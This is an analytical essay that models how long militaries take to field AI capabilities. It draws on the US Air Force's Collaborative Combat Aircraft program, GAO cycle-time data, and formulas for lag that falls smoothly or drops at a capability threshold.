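# Modeling military adoption lag as a function of AI capability level

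## What military adoption lag is and how it is measured

Military adoption lag is the time from when an AI capability first exists to when a military has fielded it at useful scale. Fielding means putting a working system, with trained users and support, into the units that will fight with it. The lag matters because AI forecasters mostly give dates for the technology, while governments and strategists want dates for shifts in military power. If an AI able to transform war exists in year X, adding the lag gives the year when a military has it in use. The AI may itself shorten the lag, because it could take over much of the design, coding and planning needed to get from a laboratory result to an equipped squadron.

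### Where the clock starts and stops

The measured lag depends heavily on the start and end points chosen. One example is the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), a jet-powered drone that accompanies crewed fighters. AI-driven software flies it, and a human pilot gives it high-level directions. Measurement could start in August 2020, when an AI agent defeated an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator, as the Pentagon research agency DARPA (2023) reported. It could also start with a contract. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*, the Air Force hired the two companies to build and test prototypes in April 2024 and ordered production aircraft from both in June 2026.

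There are several places to stop the clock, too. The autonomy software has to meet the Air Force's criteria for an initial capability by summer 2027. The service expects at least 150 aircraft by the end of the decade, and Trevithick and Altman (2026), in *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*, give its goal as at least 500 by 2032. The resulting lags, in rounded years, are:

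| Clock starts | Software meets initial criteria (summer 2027) | 150 aircraft (about 2030) | 500 aircraft (2032) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI beats a pilot in a simulator (August 2020) | 7 | 10 | 12 |
| Prototype contracts (April 2024) | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| Production contracts (June 2026) | 1 | 4 | 6 |

The same technology therefore has a lag of one year or of twelve. Every end date in the table is planned and may slip. The 2020 start date is also disputable, because winning a simulated dogfight takes a narrower skill than working as a wingman. Some of the years since then went into developing the wingman capability rather than fielding it. For general-purpose AI models, the start date is ambiguous because a developer may have a model in-house for months before releasing it. Measuring from public release gives a shorter lag than measuring from when the developer first had the model.

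One could also measure the lag to the point where a system affects the balance of power, but that comes later than any delivery and can't be determined from a contract. For turning AI forecasts into military ones, the most sensible start and end points are first existence and useful scale, because forecasters supply a date for first existence and a handful of aircraft in a test unit is too few to decide a war. "Useful scale" is a judgement call, and for the CCA one could defend 150 aircraft or 500.

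### One system from requirement to squadron

The Air Force began the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) program to address cost and fleet size. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025), its fleet had shrunk since the 1990s, while Chinese missiles and air defenses had made control of the air harder to win. Planners used a working figure of 1,000 drones, two for each of 500 advanced fighters. The program drew on about a decade of autonomy research. Machine-learning agents first controlled the flight of a real fighter in December 2022, more than two years after the simulator match. DefenseScoop (2024) reported 21 test flights in a modified F-16 by September 2023.

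Development and purchase went quickly by Pentagon standards. Five companies received initial contracts in January 2024, and the Air Force kept two of them in April. Their prototypes first flew in August and October 2025, according to TWZ's *USAF Orders Both General Atomics’ FQ-42 And Anduril’s FQ-44 Into Production*. The production contracts came four months ahead of schedule. The Air Force bought the autonomy software separately from the aircraft. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*, six vendors can sell it software over six years, and three of them are competing in the first of two six-month rounds that end with one primary supplier. A government-owned architecture lets software from any of the six run on different aircraft, so the Air Force can upgrade the AI without waiting for a new airframe.

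Testing has overlapped with all of this. In April 2026 a General Atomics prototype crashed shortly after takeoff, and test flights of that type stopped for about six weeks before resuming with a software fix. By November, CCAs were flying in formation and practising air combat beyond visual range, as Stassis reported in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (2026). In early December four of them flew from Nevada to Florida for their first large exercise with crewed fighters. The trip itself took preparation because federal rules tightly restrict where uncrewed aircraft may fly. Trevithick and Altman quote an officer who expects pilots' growing trust in the drones to be as valuable as the technical findings.

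Ryan (2026), in *Air Force CCA Aircraft Move Into Early Production*, reported the first Ohio-built Anduril aircraft leaving the line in July, and Aerospace America gives the factory's planned capacity as up to 150 a year. At that rate, the factory would need nearly seven years to build the 1,000 aircraft the Air Force eventually wants, however good the software is. Training looks easy by comparison, since operators and maintainers in one exercise learned the Anduril aircraft within a week.

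Learning to fight with a new technology takes longer. The Air Force has set up an Experimental Operations Unit in which ordinary operators, rather than test pilots, control the prototypes and work out the first tactics, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*. Reorganizing a whole force around a technology is a much bigger job. Plummer's *The Case for Caution* (2025) describes the "Pentomic" Army of the 1950s, a redesign around tactical nuclear weapons that took nearly a decade and left the Army less ready for real missions in the meantime. Plummer advises against reorganizing the US military around AI until operators trust it and it has proved reliable. If commanders agree, part of the lag is deliberate, and a faster design process would not remove it.

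How much a more capable AI could speed up each of these stages depends on the kind of work involved. Writing requirements, designing aircraft, coding, comparing bids, analysing test data and drafting tactics are mostly thinking work. Flight tests, production and preparing bases are mostly physical. Budget approval, airspace clearance and winning pilots' trust are mostly institutional. A single stage can combine these kinds of work. After the April crash, finding the fault was thinking work, but proving the fix required flying again. In January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service, concept development for the second batch of CCAs was waiting for Congress to approve that year's funding, so an AI that could do the concept work faster would not have started it any sooner.

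### How long fielding takes now

The best public record of US fielding times comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) measures cycle time, the number of months from program start to initial operational capability. A system usually reaches that point when some units have it in its minimum useful form and can operate and maintain it. For major programs, the average is now just over 12 years. The 43 programs that have reached initial capability took an average of 132 months, or 11 years, and the expected average for another 17 is 149 months. The average excludes six programs, most of them badly delayed, that have yet to set new dates. GAO expects the average to rise.

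The Pentagon also has a faster route, the middle tier of acquisition, with a limit of five years for prototyping or fielding. That limit is a target and does not show how long programs take on average. The F-15EX fighter, which entered with mature technology, reached full-rate production within five years. But 18 of the 40 programs that entered between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technology, and under current plans, the program to put new engines on the B-52 bomber will take 14 years from entry to initial capability.

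These numbers measure adoption lag only loosely. GAO counts from the start of a program, which may come years after the technology exists or, as with the immature middle-tier programs, years before it works. It stops counting when the first units have the system, well before the system is in wide use. The average also includes programs for submarines, aircraft carriers and satellites, which have little in common with an AI model.

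Software can move much faster. Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to detect objects in video automatically, went from training its algorithms to live operational use in under a year, according to Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*. Developers of Delta, Ukraine's system for combining drone, satellite and sensor data, delivered updates to units in combat within days. Some of the contrast between Maven and the 12-year figure comes from the choice of endpoints. Maven's lag is measured from the start of algorithm training, rather than from when object detection first existed, and only up to first live use. Kreps also warns that doctrine, training and oversight trail behind such quick deployments. If so, the force has the software before it has fully fielded it.

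Software does not guarantee speed either. The next-generation control system for GPS satellites was in development for over 13 years and cost more than $7 billion before the Air Force's acquisition chief recommended cancelling it. Its problems included software developed without enough user feedback. The gap between Maven and the average major program therefore reflects hardware, management and measurement. It does not show that lag falls as AI improves, because none of these comparisons holds the type of system fixed while the AI gets better.

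### Capability, deployment and transformation

Similar confusion about endpoints runs through forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all cognitive work about as well as human professionals. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organization RAND, set the bar at "most economically valuable work" and separate three stages:

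- **Capability existence:** a system with the ability exists for the first time, probably inside the company that developed it.
- **Operational deployment:** the ability has become part of widely used products or workflows, but broad effects have yet to appear.
- **Societal transformation onset:** the ability begins to affect productivity, labor markets, national security or geopolitics measurably and at significant scale.

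Military adoption lag is the time between when a capability exists and when armed forces deploy it operationally. Broader effects on society can take longer still, so a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right. A change in the balance of power is also a societal transformation, so a forecaster who goes straight from an AGI date to a new balance of power leaves out the steps in between, including military deployment.

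Sarma and colleagues also warn against assuming that historical gaps will hold for AI. The electrification of American factories took two to four decades to produce sector-wide productivity gains, whereas ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of launch. The ChatGPT comparison is weak for militaries, because fast sign-ups don't show that the slow stages of fielding a weapon would go faster. More relevantly, they suggest that sufficiently capable AI might help bring about its own deployment and so shorten the stages, but they don't estimate by how much.

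### Capability level, baseline work and speed-up

Measuring the lag takes three quantities. One is capability level, written A, a single number for how able the best available AI is. Its meaning depends on the index used. The evaluation group METR estimates how long a task, measured in human working time, a model can complete with a 50 percent chance of success; Sarma and colleagues cite a figure of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025. They also cite an index built on tests of human cognition, on which GPT-4 scores 27 percent and GPT-5 scores 57 percent. Because task length has no upper limit but a percentage score cannot exceed 100, "the lag halves when A doubles" would be a different claim on each index. A single number also doesn't show how uneven a model's abilities are, since a model can be superb at code and poor at something else a fielding effort needs.

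Baseline work, written W, is the number of years a fielding effort would take at today's pace. If we take GAO's average at face value, W is about 12 for a typical major program. For an effort like Maven, it might be one or two.

The speed-up s is the number of years of baseline work the effort completes per calendar year. Today s equals 1 by definition. If s is constant, the adoption lag L is W divided by s, so 12 years of baseline work at a speed-up of 3 take four calendar years. Because s describes the whole effort, an AI that writes code twenty times faster leaves s close to 1 if the program spends most of its time on flight tests, factories and approvals. Models of a shrinking lag differ mainly in how they make s depend on A.

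### Two defaults: zero lag and constant lag

The simplest assumption is a lag of zero, meaning that military power shifts in the year the capability exists, which amounts to an unlimited speed-up. This may be nearly right for a capability that needs no new equipment and few new users, such as a hacking tool that a government could run the week it received it, but it is plainly wrong for anything like the CCA.

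The other default is a constant lag, in which a forecaster adds the same number of years whatever the AI can do, so s stays at 1. If a capability exists in 2030 and W is 12, zero lag puts the military shift in 2030 and constant lag puts it in 2042. That gap is nearly as wide as the one between two prominent forecasts that Sarma and colleagues cited in early 2026, roughly 2033 from the forecasting site Metaculus and 2047 from a survey of AI researchers, although those two define their targets differently. An unstated assumption about fielding can therefore undo the precision of a careful forecast of when AGI arrives.

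A lag that starts at today's length and shrinks as A rises lies between the two defaults. GAO's average rose over the past year while AI improved very quickly, but that is weak evidence for a constant lag. The average of 11 or 12 years mostly describes programs that began long before AI could do much of their work, so it would be about the same today whether or not AI is going to speed up the programs starting now.

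## Lag that falls smoothly as AI improves

The simplest way to model a shrinking lag is to make it a smooth function of AI capability, so that each gain in capability shortens it a little. *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* (Nelson and Phelps, 1966) presents a model of this kind, with education in place of AI. It starts with American farmers, among whom the better educated tended to adopt useful innovations earlier because they could judge the information in farm journals and from seed companies. A farmer who couldn't was prudent to wait until better-educated friends had tried the technique successfully.

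Their first model has two levels of technology. The theoretical level, T(t), is what producers would be using at time t if new techniques spread instantly. The level in practice is what they actually use; call it P(t), since A is taken. One equation links the two:

P(t) = T(t − w(h)), with w′(h) < 0

Here h is an index of average education among the people in a position to innovate, and w(h) is the lag in years. The condition on the right means the lag gets shorter as education rises. If w is 8, producers today are using the best techniques of eight years ago. When the frontier T grows at a steady rate and h is constant, the technology in use grows at that same rate. Better education brings the technology in use closer to the frontier but doesn't change its long-run growth rate. A shorter lag is therefore worth more when the frontier moves faster, and has no value if the frontier isn't moving.

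Nelson and Phelps thought it unreasonable that the lag in this model does not depend on how profitable the not-yet-adopted techniques are, and unrealistic that a rise in education shortens the lag immediately. They considered their second model, in which practice catches up faster the further it has fallen behind, somewhat more realistic.

### Putting AI in place of education

Replacing h with A gives a lag L(A) that falls as AI capability rises. Holding h constant is reasonable because the education of a workforce changes over a generation, but AI capability can change several times within one fielding effort. While the lag is shrinking, practice advances faster than theory. For example, if the lag shortens by three months every year, practice advances 1.25 times as fast as theory until the shortening stops.

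If A rises over time, it is also unclear whether to measure it when a technique appears or when a firm adopts it. This doesn't matter for education, h, if it is constant, because its value is the same on both dates. With AI, the two dates can be years apart, and the choice between them matters more than the exact shape of the curve.

The 1966 model also treats education and the frontier as separate quantities, while AI is both, because a military can field a new AI model and also use it to help with the fielding. In addition, h describes the people adopting the technology, while A describes the best AI anywhere. If a program office uses an older AI model, or has none cleared for its classified data, the formula will give too short a lag unless A stands for the AI the office actually has.

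A model can include AI capability without making the adoption lag depend on it. In *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), a macroeconomic model, more capable AI can perform a larger share of tasks, but firms adopt automation along an S-shaped curve whose speed is a separate parameter, unaffected by capability. Nelson and Phelps made a similar criticism of the growth theory of their day, which counted education as raising output in routine jobs but left out its effect on adoption.

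### Two formulas and a floor

There are two common ways to write a smoothly falling quantity. The exponential form is

L = F + (W − F) × exp(−c(A − A₀))

and the power-law form is

L = F + (W − F) × (A/A₀)^(−ε)

The parameters are:

- W, the baseline work, which is also the lag at today's capability.
- F, the floor, meaning calendar time that no gain in AI capability removes. AI can shorten only the remaining W − F years, so the speed-up s applies to that part alone.
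- A₀, today's capability level on whichever index the forecaster has chosen.
- c, used in the exponential form, which sets how much of the reducible part disappears with each additional point of A. At c = 0.07, ten points roughly halve it.
- ε, used in the power-law form, the elasticity of fielding speed to capability. It is the percentage by which fielding speeds up when A rises by 1 percent. At ε = 0.5, quadrupling A halves the reducible part.

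Suppose W is 10, F is 2 and ε is 0.5. Quadrupling A cuts the lag from 10 years to 6, and quadrupling it again cuts the lag to 4, but further progress never brings it below 2. The exponential form gives the same numbers if c is 0.07 and the index rises by ten points at each step. The two forms are the same curve with A on different scales, because a power law in A is an exponential in the logarithm of A. The exponential form suits an index that is already logarithmic, while the power law suits one that multiplies, like task length.

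The floor, F, is hard to set, and for most programs its value is a guess. It should include only the lag that would remain however good the AI became. Anduril's production capacity, for example, should not count as a floor, because the company could build a second factory.

A high floor is also easy to confuse with a low elasticity, because either would fit a record in which the lag has barely moved. Sarma and colleagues describe a "slow diffusion" position, on which regulatory approval, liability, organizational change and infrastructure delay adoption whatever the AI can do. One could express that as ε close to zero or as F close to W. The two choices give different lags at very high capability. With W = 10 years, no floor and an elasticity of 0.05, a millionfold gain in A would halve the lag, whereas with a floor of nine years no gain in A would bring it below nine. A forecaster who cares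 about superintelligence, AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, needs to decide which of the two they mean.

### Adding up work while the AI improves

Both formulas convert a capability level into a lag, but neither specifies which day's capability to use. Taking the capability on the day fielding begins gives a start-date lag. For an effort starting today, s is 1 and the lag is W. Using a start-date lag means assuming that engineers on a ten-year program begun in 2026 will still be using 2026 AI in 2036.

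The alternative is an accumulated-work lag, which adds up the work done at a speed that keeps rising. Leave the floor aside for the moment and suppose that the logarithm of A grows by g per year, so that A = A₀ × exp(gt). With the power-law form, the speed-up after t years is

s(t) = (A/A₀)^ε = exp(εgt) = exp(kt), where k = g × ε

So k is the growth rate of log capability times the elasticity of fielding speed to capability. The effort is complete when the work done adds up to W. Integrating exp(kt) from 0 to L gives (exp(kL) − 1)/k, and setting that equal to W and solving for L gives

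L = ln(1 + kW) / k

As k approaches zero, L approaches W, which is the constant-lag default.

As an illustration (these are not estimates), take W = 10 and k = 0.5 per year. The effort completes 1.3 years' worth of baseline work in its first year, 2.1 in its second and 3.5 in its third. By then about three years of work remain, the speed-up is 4.5 and rising, and the effort finishes after 3.6 years. The start-date rule gives 10 years for the same effort. Other values, also illustrative, give these lags in years:

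| Baseline work W | k = 0.08 | k = 0.25 | k = 0.5 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 7.3 | 5.0 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 11.9 | 7.2 | 4.8 | 3.0 |

The start-date rule also has the odd consequence that starting later can mean finishing earlier. At k = 0.5, a ten-year effort that starts two years from now would have a lag of 3.7 years and finish 5.7 years from now, more than four years ahead of an identical effort that started today. Waiting 3.2 years would give the earliest finish. But a team that started today could switch to better AI as it came out, so starting early would never delay completion. Under the accumulated-work rule, a two-year delay moves completion from 3.6 years from now to 4.1.

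The start-date rule makes sense for an effort that locks in its tools, for example because a contract specifies the methods or a security approval covers only one version of a model. Military programs do this to some extent, so their true lag probably lies between the start-date lag and the accumulated-work lag. For an effort lasting many years, the accumulated-work lag seems the better starting point.

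### Why the baseline matters less than its size suggests

In the example, doubling the baseline work W from 10 to 20 years adds only 1.2 years to the lag, because the extra work comes at the end, when the effort is already moving at six times today's pace and still accelerating. In general, one more year of baseline work adds about 1/(1 + kW) years to the lag. That is two months here, so it hardly matters whether GAO's average for major programs is 11 years or 12.

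Doubling k cuts the lag from 3.6 years to 2.4, so once kW is large, an error in k changes the estimated lag more than a proportionally equal error in W. This is a problem for forecasters, who have audited figures for W but no measurements of k. W matters more when k is small. At k = 0.08, for example, doubling W from 10 to 20 adds 4.6 years to the lag.

Short efforts also gain little from the acceleration, because they end before the AI has improved much. At k = 0.5, a one-year software project takes about 0.8 years. Steady progress in AI therefore reduces the relative difference in length between long and short efforts. A ten-year program goes from ten times as long as a one-year project to about four and a half times as long.

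METR's time horizon, a measure of task length, is one possible choice for A. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), it has doubled every 131 days since 2023, which makes g about 1.93 per year. A k of 0.5 then requires an elasticity of about 0.26, meaning that each doubling of the horizon speeds up fielding by about 20 percent. The trend would also have to continue for the 3.6 years that the ten-year effort would then take, multiplying the horizon by about a thousand. The same paper gives a slower doubling time of 196 days for 2019 to 2025. At that rate, with the same elasticity, the ten-year effort would take 4.4 years.

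### Why the order of stages matters

With the floor restored, the total lag also depends on when the fixed stage occurs. Suppose 2 of the 10 years are fixed and AI can speed up the other 8, with k still 0.5. If the fixed stage comes first, AI improves in the meantime, so the other work starts at 2.7 times today's pace and takes 1.8 years, for a total of 3.8. If the fixed stage comes last, the other work starts at today's pace and takes 3.2 years, for a total of 5.2. If the fixed stage comes halfway through the work, the total is 4.6 years.

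How much the two-year fixed stage lengthens the effort therefore depends on when it happens. Compared with an effort in which AI could speed up all ten years of work, it adds about 0.2 years at the beginning and 1.6 years at the end. An unavoidable delay adds the least time when it comes before the work that AI can speed up, because that work is then done later, with better AI.

Military hardware tends to have the less favorable order, with most of the thinking work early and the flight tests and production late. Two fixed years in ten may also be too few for an aircraft. With five fixed years, the total would be 5.4 years if they came first and 7.5 if they came last. Some fixed delays also come early, such as waiting for Congress to approve funds, and in this model they add less to the total than their length suggests.

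If we add F to the accumulated-work lag for the other stages, we assume that the fixed stage comes last. That is a fair default for an aircraft, but it is too pessimistic if a program can run its fixed stages alongside the others, as the Air Force has partly done by testing its drones while development continued. If the fixed two years ran entirely in parallel with the other eight, the total would be 3.2 years.

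### How the capability index bends the curve

Whether the lag falls smoothly depends partly on which measure of AI capability it is plotted against. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) divide measures of AI performance into bounded ones, such as benchmark scores, and unbounded ones, such as the time horizon. Benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve as training compute multiplies, rising slowly, then quickly, and then flattening near the maximum even while the underlying ability keeps growing.

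To illustrate the effect on a lag, suppose the start-date lag is 10 years when the time horizon is one hour, with an elasticity of 0.26 and no floor. Suppose also that models with a ten-hour horizon solve half the questions on a benchmark, and that the odds of solving a question rise in proportion to the horizon.

| Time horizon (hours) | Benchmark score | Lag (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 10 |
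| 10 | 50% | 5.5 |
| 100 | 91% | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 99% | 1.7 |
| 10,000 | 99.9% | 0.9 |

Each tenfold gain in the horizon cuts the lag by 45 percent, so the decline looks smooth when the lag is plotted against the horizon on a logarithmic scale. Plotted against the benchmark score, the lag falls gently at first and then steeply, with the last nine points removing more than two-thirds of what remained. Someone who saw only the scores might conclude that fielding had reached a threshold.

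A pass/fail measure makes the step even sharper. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research organization Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of its general capabilities index. Scores on the index have been rising while the pass/fail result has stayed at "fail", so if a future model passes, steady progress will show up as a jump.

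Choosing an index also means making an assumption about how people use the AI. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers. One checks the AI's code at regular intervals and wants fewer errors within each interval, so the gains run out as accuracy nears 100 percent. The other gives the AI longer and longer tasks and keeps gaining. A program office that reviewed every document in fixed-size pieces would be like the first engineer, and its speed-up would reach a limit however much the time horizon grew.

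Even the time horizon doesn't have equally spaced units. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. They found that tasks that take a person 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. An elasticity fitted to the first gain would probably be too low for the second.

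The accumulated-work formula needs only k, which does not depend on the index. Squaring the index doubles g and halves ε, so their product stays the same. Measurement errors that shift every horizon by the same factor don't affect k either. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a plausible systematic error in the human task times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variant of the analysis.

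The protection disappears if g and ε come from different indices. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with ones based on work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend would predict. Multiplying an elasticity estimated on internal work by benchmark growth would therefore make k too high.

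An index can also become less precise for the most capable models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) discusses a model with an estimated horizon of 12 hours and a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was so wide because METR's tasks at the time had become too easy to separate the best models. METR has since added longer tasks, but anyone fitting a lag curve to the newest models still has to accept horizontal error bars about that wide.

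### No one has estimated the elasticity

The main objection to this model is that ε is a guess. No one has estimated how much faster a military fields systems when AI capability rises by a given amount, and without that number the formula can produce almost any lag between zero and W. The data needed for an estimate barely exist, because most major programs that began after AI became useful for this kind of work haven't finished. Capability has also risen year after year, so a simple trend couldn't separate its effect from those of acquisition reforms and wartime urgency.

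Defenders of the smooth form can reply that a constant lag also assumes a value for the elasticity, zero, and no one has estimated that either. They can also point to measurements from other kinds of work. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) reports the closest one, an experiment in which more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did professional tasks, most of them using one of 13 AI models. Each year of progress in the models cut the time per task by about 8 percent. If fielding sped up at the same rate, k would be about 0.08, and work that takes ten years at the baseline pace would take a little over seven.

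That figure could be too low, because participants had only a chat window with limited tools and the tasks took about 26 minutes on average. Models that work for hours unattended might save proportionally more. It could also be too high, since none of the tasks involved waiting for a test range or an approval. Using AI raised earnings by only $0.34 per minute on tasks that required several steps with outside tools, compared with $1.58 on analytical tasks, and fielding involves many steps of the first kind. Merali also found that the quality of the models' own work rose with computing power, while the quality of people's work with AI stayed flat. If program offices behave the same way, better models will help them less than benchmarks suggest until the offices delegate more work to the models.

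A much larger effect comes from AI research itself. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put the pace of capability progress there at roughly twice its earlier rate (range 1.3 to 3) and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. Still, the result shows that AI can speed up a large organization's work, not only single tasks. But AI research at Anthropic is close to a best case for a high elasticity, because the work happens mostly on computers and the staff build the tools they use.

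Fielding also needs judgment, at which AI has improved less. METR's latest capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included a task in which models designed new evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. The researchers considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Deciding whether a squadron is ready to fight with a new drone is closer to designing evaluations than to fixing code that an automatic test can check. Overall, the evidence makes k = 0.5 look optimistic for a whole aircraft program, though that value is more plausible for the software inside one.

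Defenders also argue that the curve will be smooth because a fielding effort consists of thousands of tasks of varying difficulty. AI may take over each task quite suddenly, once it becomes reliable enough, but if the tasks reach that point at different times, the total lag will still fall gradually. If most tasks become automatable at around the same capability level, or if a single hard task blocks everything after it, the lag will instead stay nearly flat and then drop.

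## Lag that drops when AI passes a threshold

In the threshold form, the lag stays close to today's length until AI reaches a critical capability level, then drops sharply. The usual way to write this is a logistic, or S-shaped, curve:

L = D + (W − D) / (1 + exp(m(A − A*)))

Here W is the baseline work and D is the lag after the drop, which can't be lower than the floor. A* is the critical capability level, where the lag is halfway between W and D. The parameter m sets the steepness. The middle four-fifths of the drop spans about 4.4/m points on the capability index, which is about 4.4 points at m = 1 and less than half a point at m = 10. As m grows without bound, the curve becomes a step, with a lag of W below A* and D above it.

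A forecaster could instead apply the S-curve to the speed-up, which makes the lag fall sooner. Suppose W is 10 years and AI eventually makes fielding ten times faster, so that the lag ends at one year. At the midpoint of the curve, fielding is 5.5 times faster and the lag is 1.8 years, compared with 5.5 years if the S-curve is applied to the lag itself. The difference matters less as the curve gets steeper.

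The curve is almost flat well below A*, so a long record of unchanging lags fits a threshold that AI hasn't reached yet about as well as it fits a constant lag. Such a record also gives little indication of where A* is. The case for a threshold therefore has to rest mostly on arguments about how organizations adopt AI.

### AI that needs little integration

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made one such argument in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicts a "drop-in remote worker", an AI agent that joins an organization like a new employee, uses the same software as everyone else and can work alone on a project for weeks. Weaker models need "tons of schlep", tedious work to change workflows and build infrastructure, while a drop-in worker would need far less. If that work takes longer than developing the drop-in worker, most organizations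 will still be integrating older models when it arrives, and the value they get from AI will jump.

This is a claim about commercial value, and Aschenbrenner allows that regulation or social choices could slow the rollout in fields such as medicine and law. Krueger's essay *The real AI deploys itself* goes further. It lists four sources of friction: AI may need real-world experiments to learn from, businesses must fit it into their workflows, leaders are slow to trust it, and regulation restricts its use. Krueger accepts that all four matter for today's AI, but argues that enough skilled people can already reduce each of them, and that such people are scarce. "Real AI", defined as AI at least as good as top human scientists, would make their skills abundant. It could design better experiments, learn a job by shadowing staff, persuade hesitant managers and lobby against restrictive rules.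 Krueger thinks friction might persist, but only if society makes an effort to keep it.

A commenter on *The real AI deploys itself* objected that a "Kinda Fake AI", roughly today's models plus a year of progress, will come first. The commenter argued that large companies will do the work of integrating it because the savings justify the effort. By the time real AI arrives, the commenter expected, the world will have largely adapted to its weaker predecessor, and the lag will have fallen gradually. Krueger partly agreed, replying that frictions might start to disappear before real AI exists.

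The disagreement is about whether organizations finish adopting each generation of AI before the next one arrives. Militaries probably adopt AI more slowly than large companies, so they would have more left to gain from a drop-in AI worker. On this argument, today's slowest adopters would see the biggest drop in lag, provided they allowed the better AI to be used.

### Weak links and chains of tasks

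A different argument for a threshold starts from the structure of the work. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, model an economy in which every task is essential, so the scarcest tasks, or "weak links", limit total output. If machines became infinitely productive at some of the tasks, output would rise by a factor of

(1 / (1 − x))^(σ / (1 − σ))

where x is the share of costs that those tasks account for and σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At σ = 0.3, their main value, making a third of the economy infinitely productive raises output by only about 18 percent. At 95 percent, output rises 3.6-fold. In their simulations, growth explodes only once machines have taken over the last weak links.

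Fielding has weak links too. If its stages run one after another and AI makes a share x of the baseline work instantaneous, the rest takes as long as before. The speed-up is then 1/(1 − x), which is what the formula above gives at σ = 0.5. For ten years of baseline work:

| Share of work AI makes instantaneous | Speed-up | Lag (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 10 |
| 50% | 2 | 5 |
| 90% | 10 | 1 |
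| 95% | 20 | 0.5 |
| 99% | 100 | 0.1 |

The speed-up rises sharply near 100 percent, but the lag falls in a straight line. Going from 50 to 60 percent removes a year, and so does going from 90 to 100 percent. The weak-link argument therefore doesn't by itself imply a threshold in the lag. It does imply one if stages run in parallel, because the slowest stage then sets the completion date. If the software for an aircraft takes six years and the airframe takes ten, AI that wrote the software in a week would not finish the aircraft any sooner.

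The need to check AI's work can produce something closer to a threshold. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps. A person must check any AI step that stands alone, but AI can do several neighboring steps with one check at the end. Such a chain saves a lot of checking, but it is worthwhile only if the AI is reliable at every step, since one failure spoils the whole chain.

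In one example, a worker takes 14 units of time to do two steps. The firm doesn't use AI until AI quality reaches 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Between 0.5 and about 0.92, it uses AI for the easier step only, and the time falls to about 10.3. Above 0.92, AI does both steps, and the time falls to 4 as quality approaches 1. Nearly two-thirds of the time saved comes from the last 8 percent of the quality scale.

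Even here, the time needed starts falling faster at 0.92 but doesn't drop abruptly, because the old and new arrangements take equally long at that point. A process with more steps could have many such bends, which would make the lag fall in several bursts. The lag drops abruptly only if an organization switches late, after the new arrangement has become much better than the old one. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) gives one reason this might happen. Firms may have to automate several tasks together for automation to be worthwhile, even when its quality improves smoothly.

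The order of the steps also matters. Another of Demirer and colleagues' examples has four steps, two that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. The firm uses no AI if the two kinds alternate, but uses it for both suitable steps if they are next to each other. In data on real business processes, AI likewise does a smaller share of the steps where the suitable ones are scattered. Military fielding looks more like the alternating case, because flight tests, reviews and approvals keep interrupting the desk work. A program office might therefore see little benefit from better AI until it rearranged its process.

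The last human tasks may also take a long time to automate. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models how automation produces data that makes further automation possible. In the model, the share of automated tasks rises fairly suddenly, then grows more slowly after reaching about 95 percent. This slowdown would greatly delay an explosion in economic growth. It matters less for a ten-year fielding effort, because the remaining 5 percent of tasks would take only half a year, unless they happened to be the slow ones.

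### Whether these arguments apply to a military

In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. Once a capability exists, companies still have to build useful products around it, train workers and reorganize, while governments settle laws and norms. Electricity, computing and the internet each took decades to spread. Narayanan and Kapoor are "extremely skeptical" that AI agents will be drop-in replacements that let organizations skip careful evaluation. They also distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, which depends on what people allow it to do.

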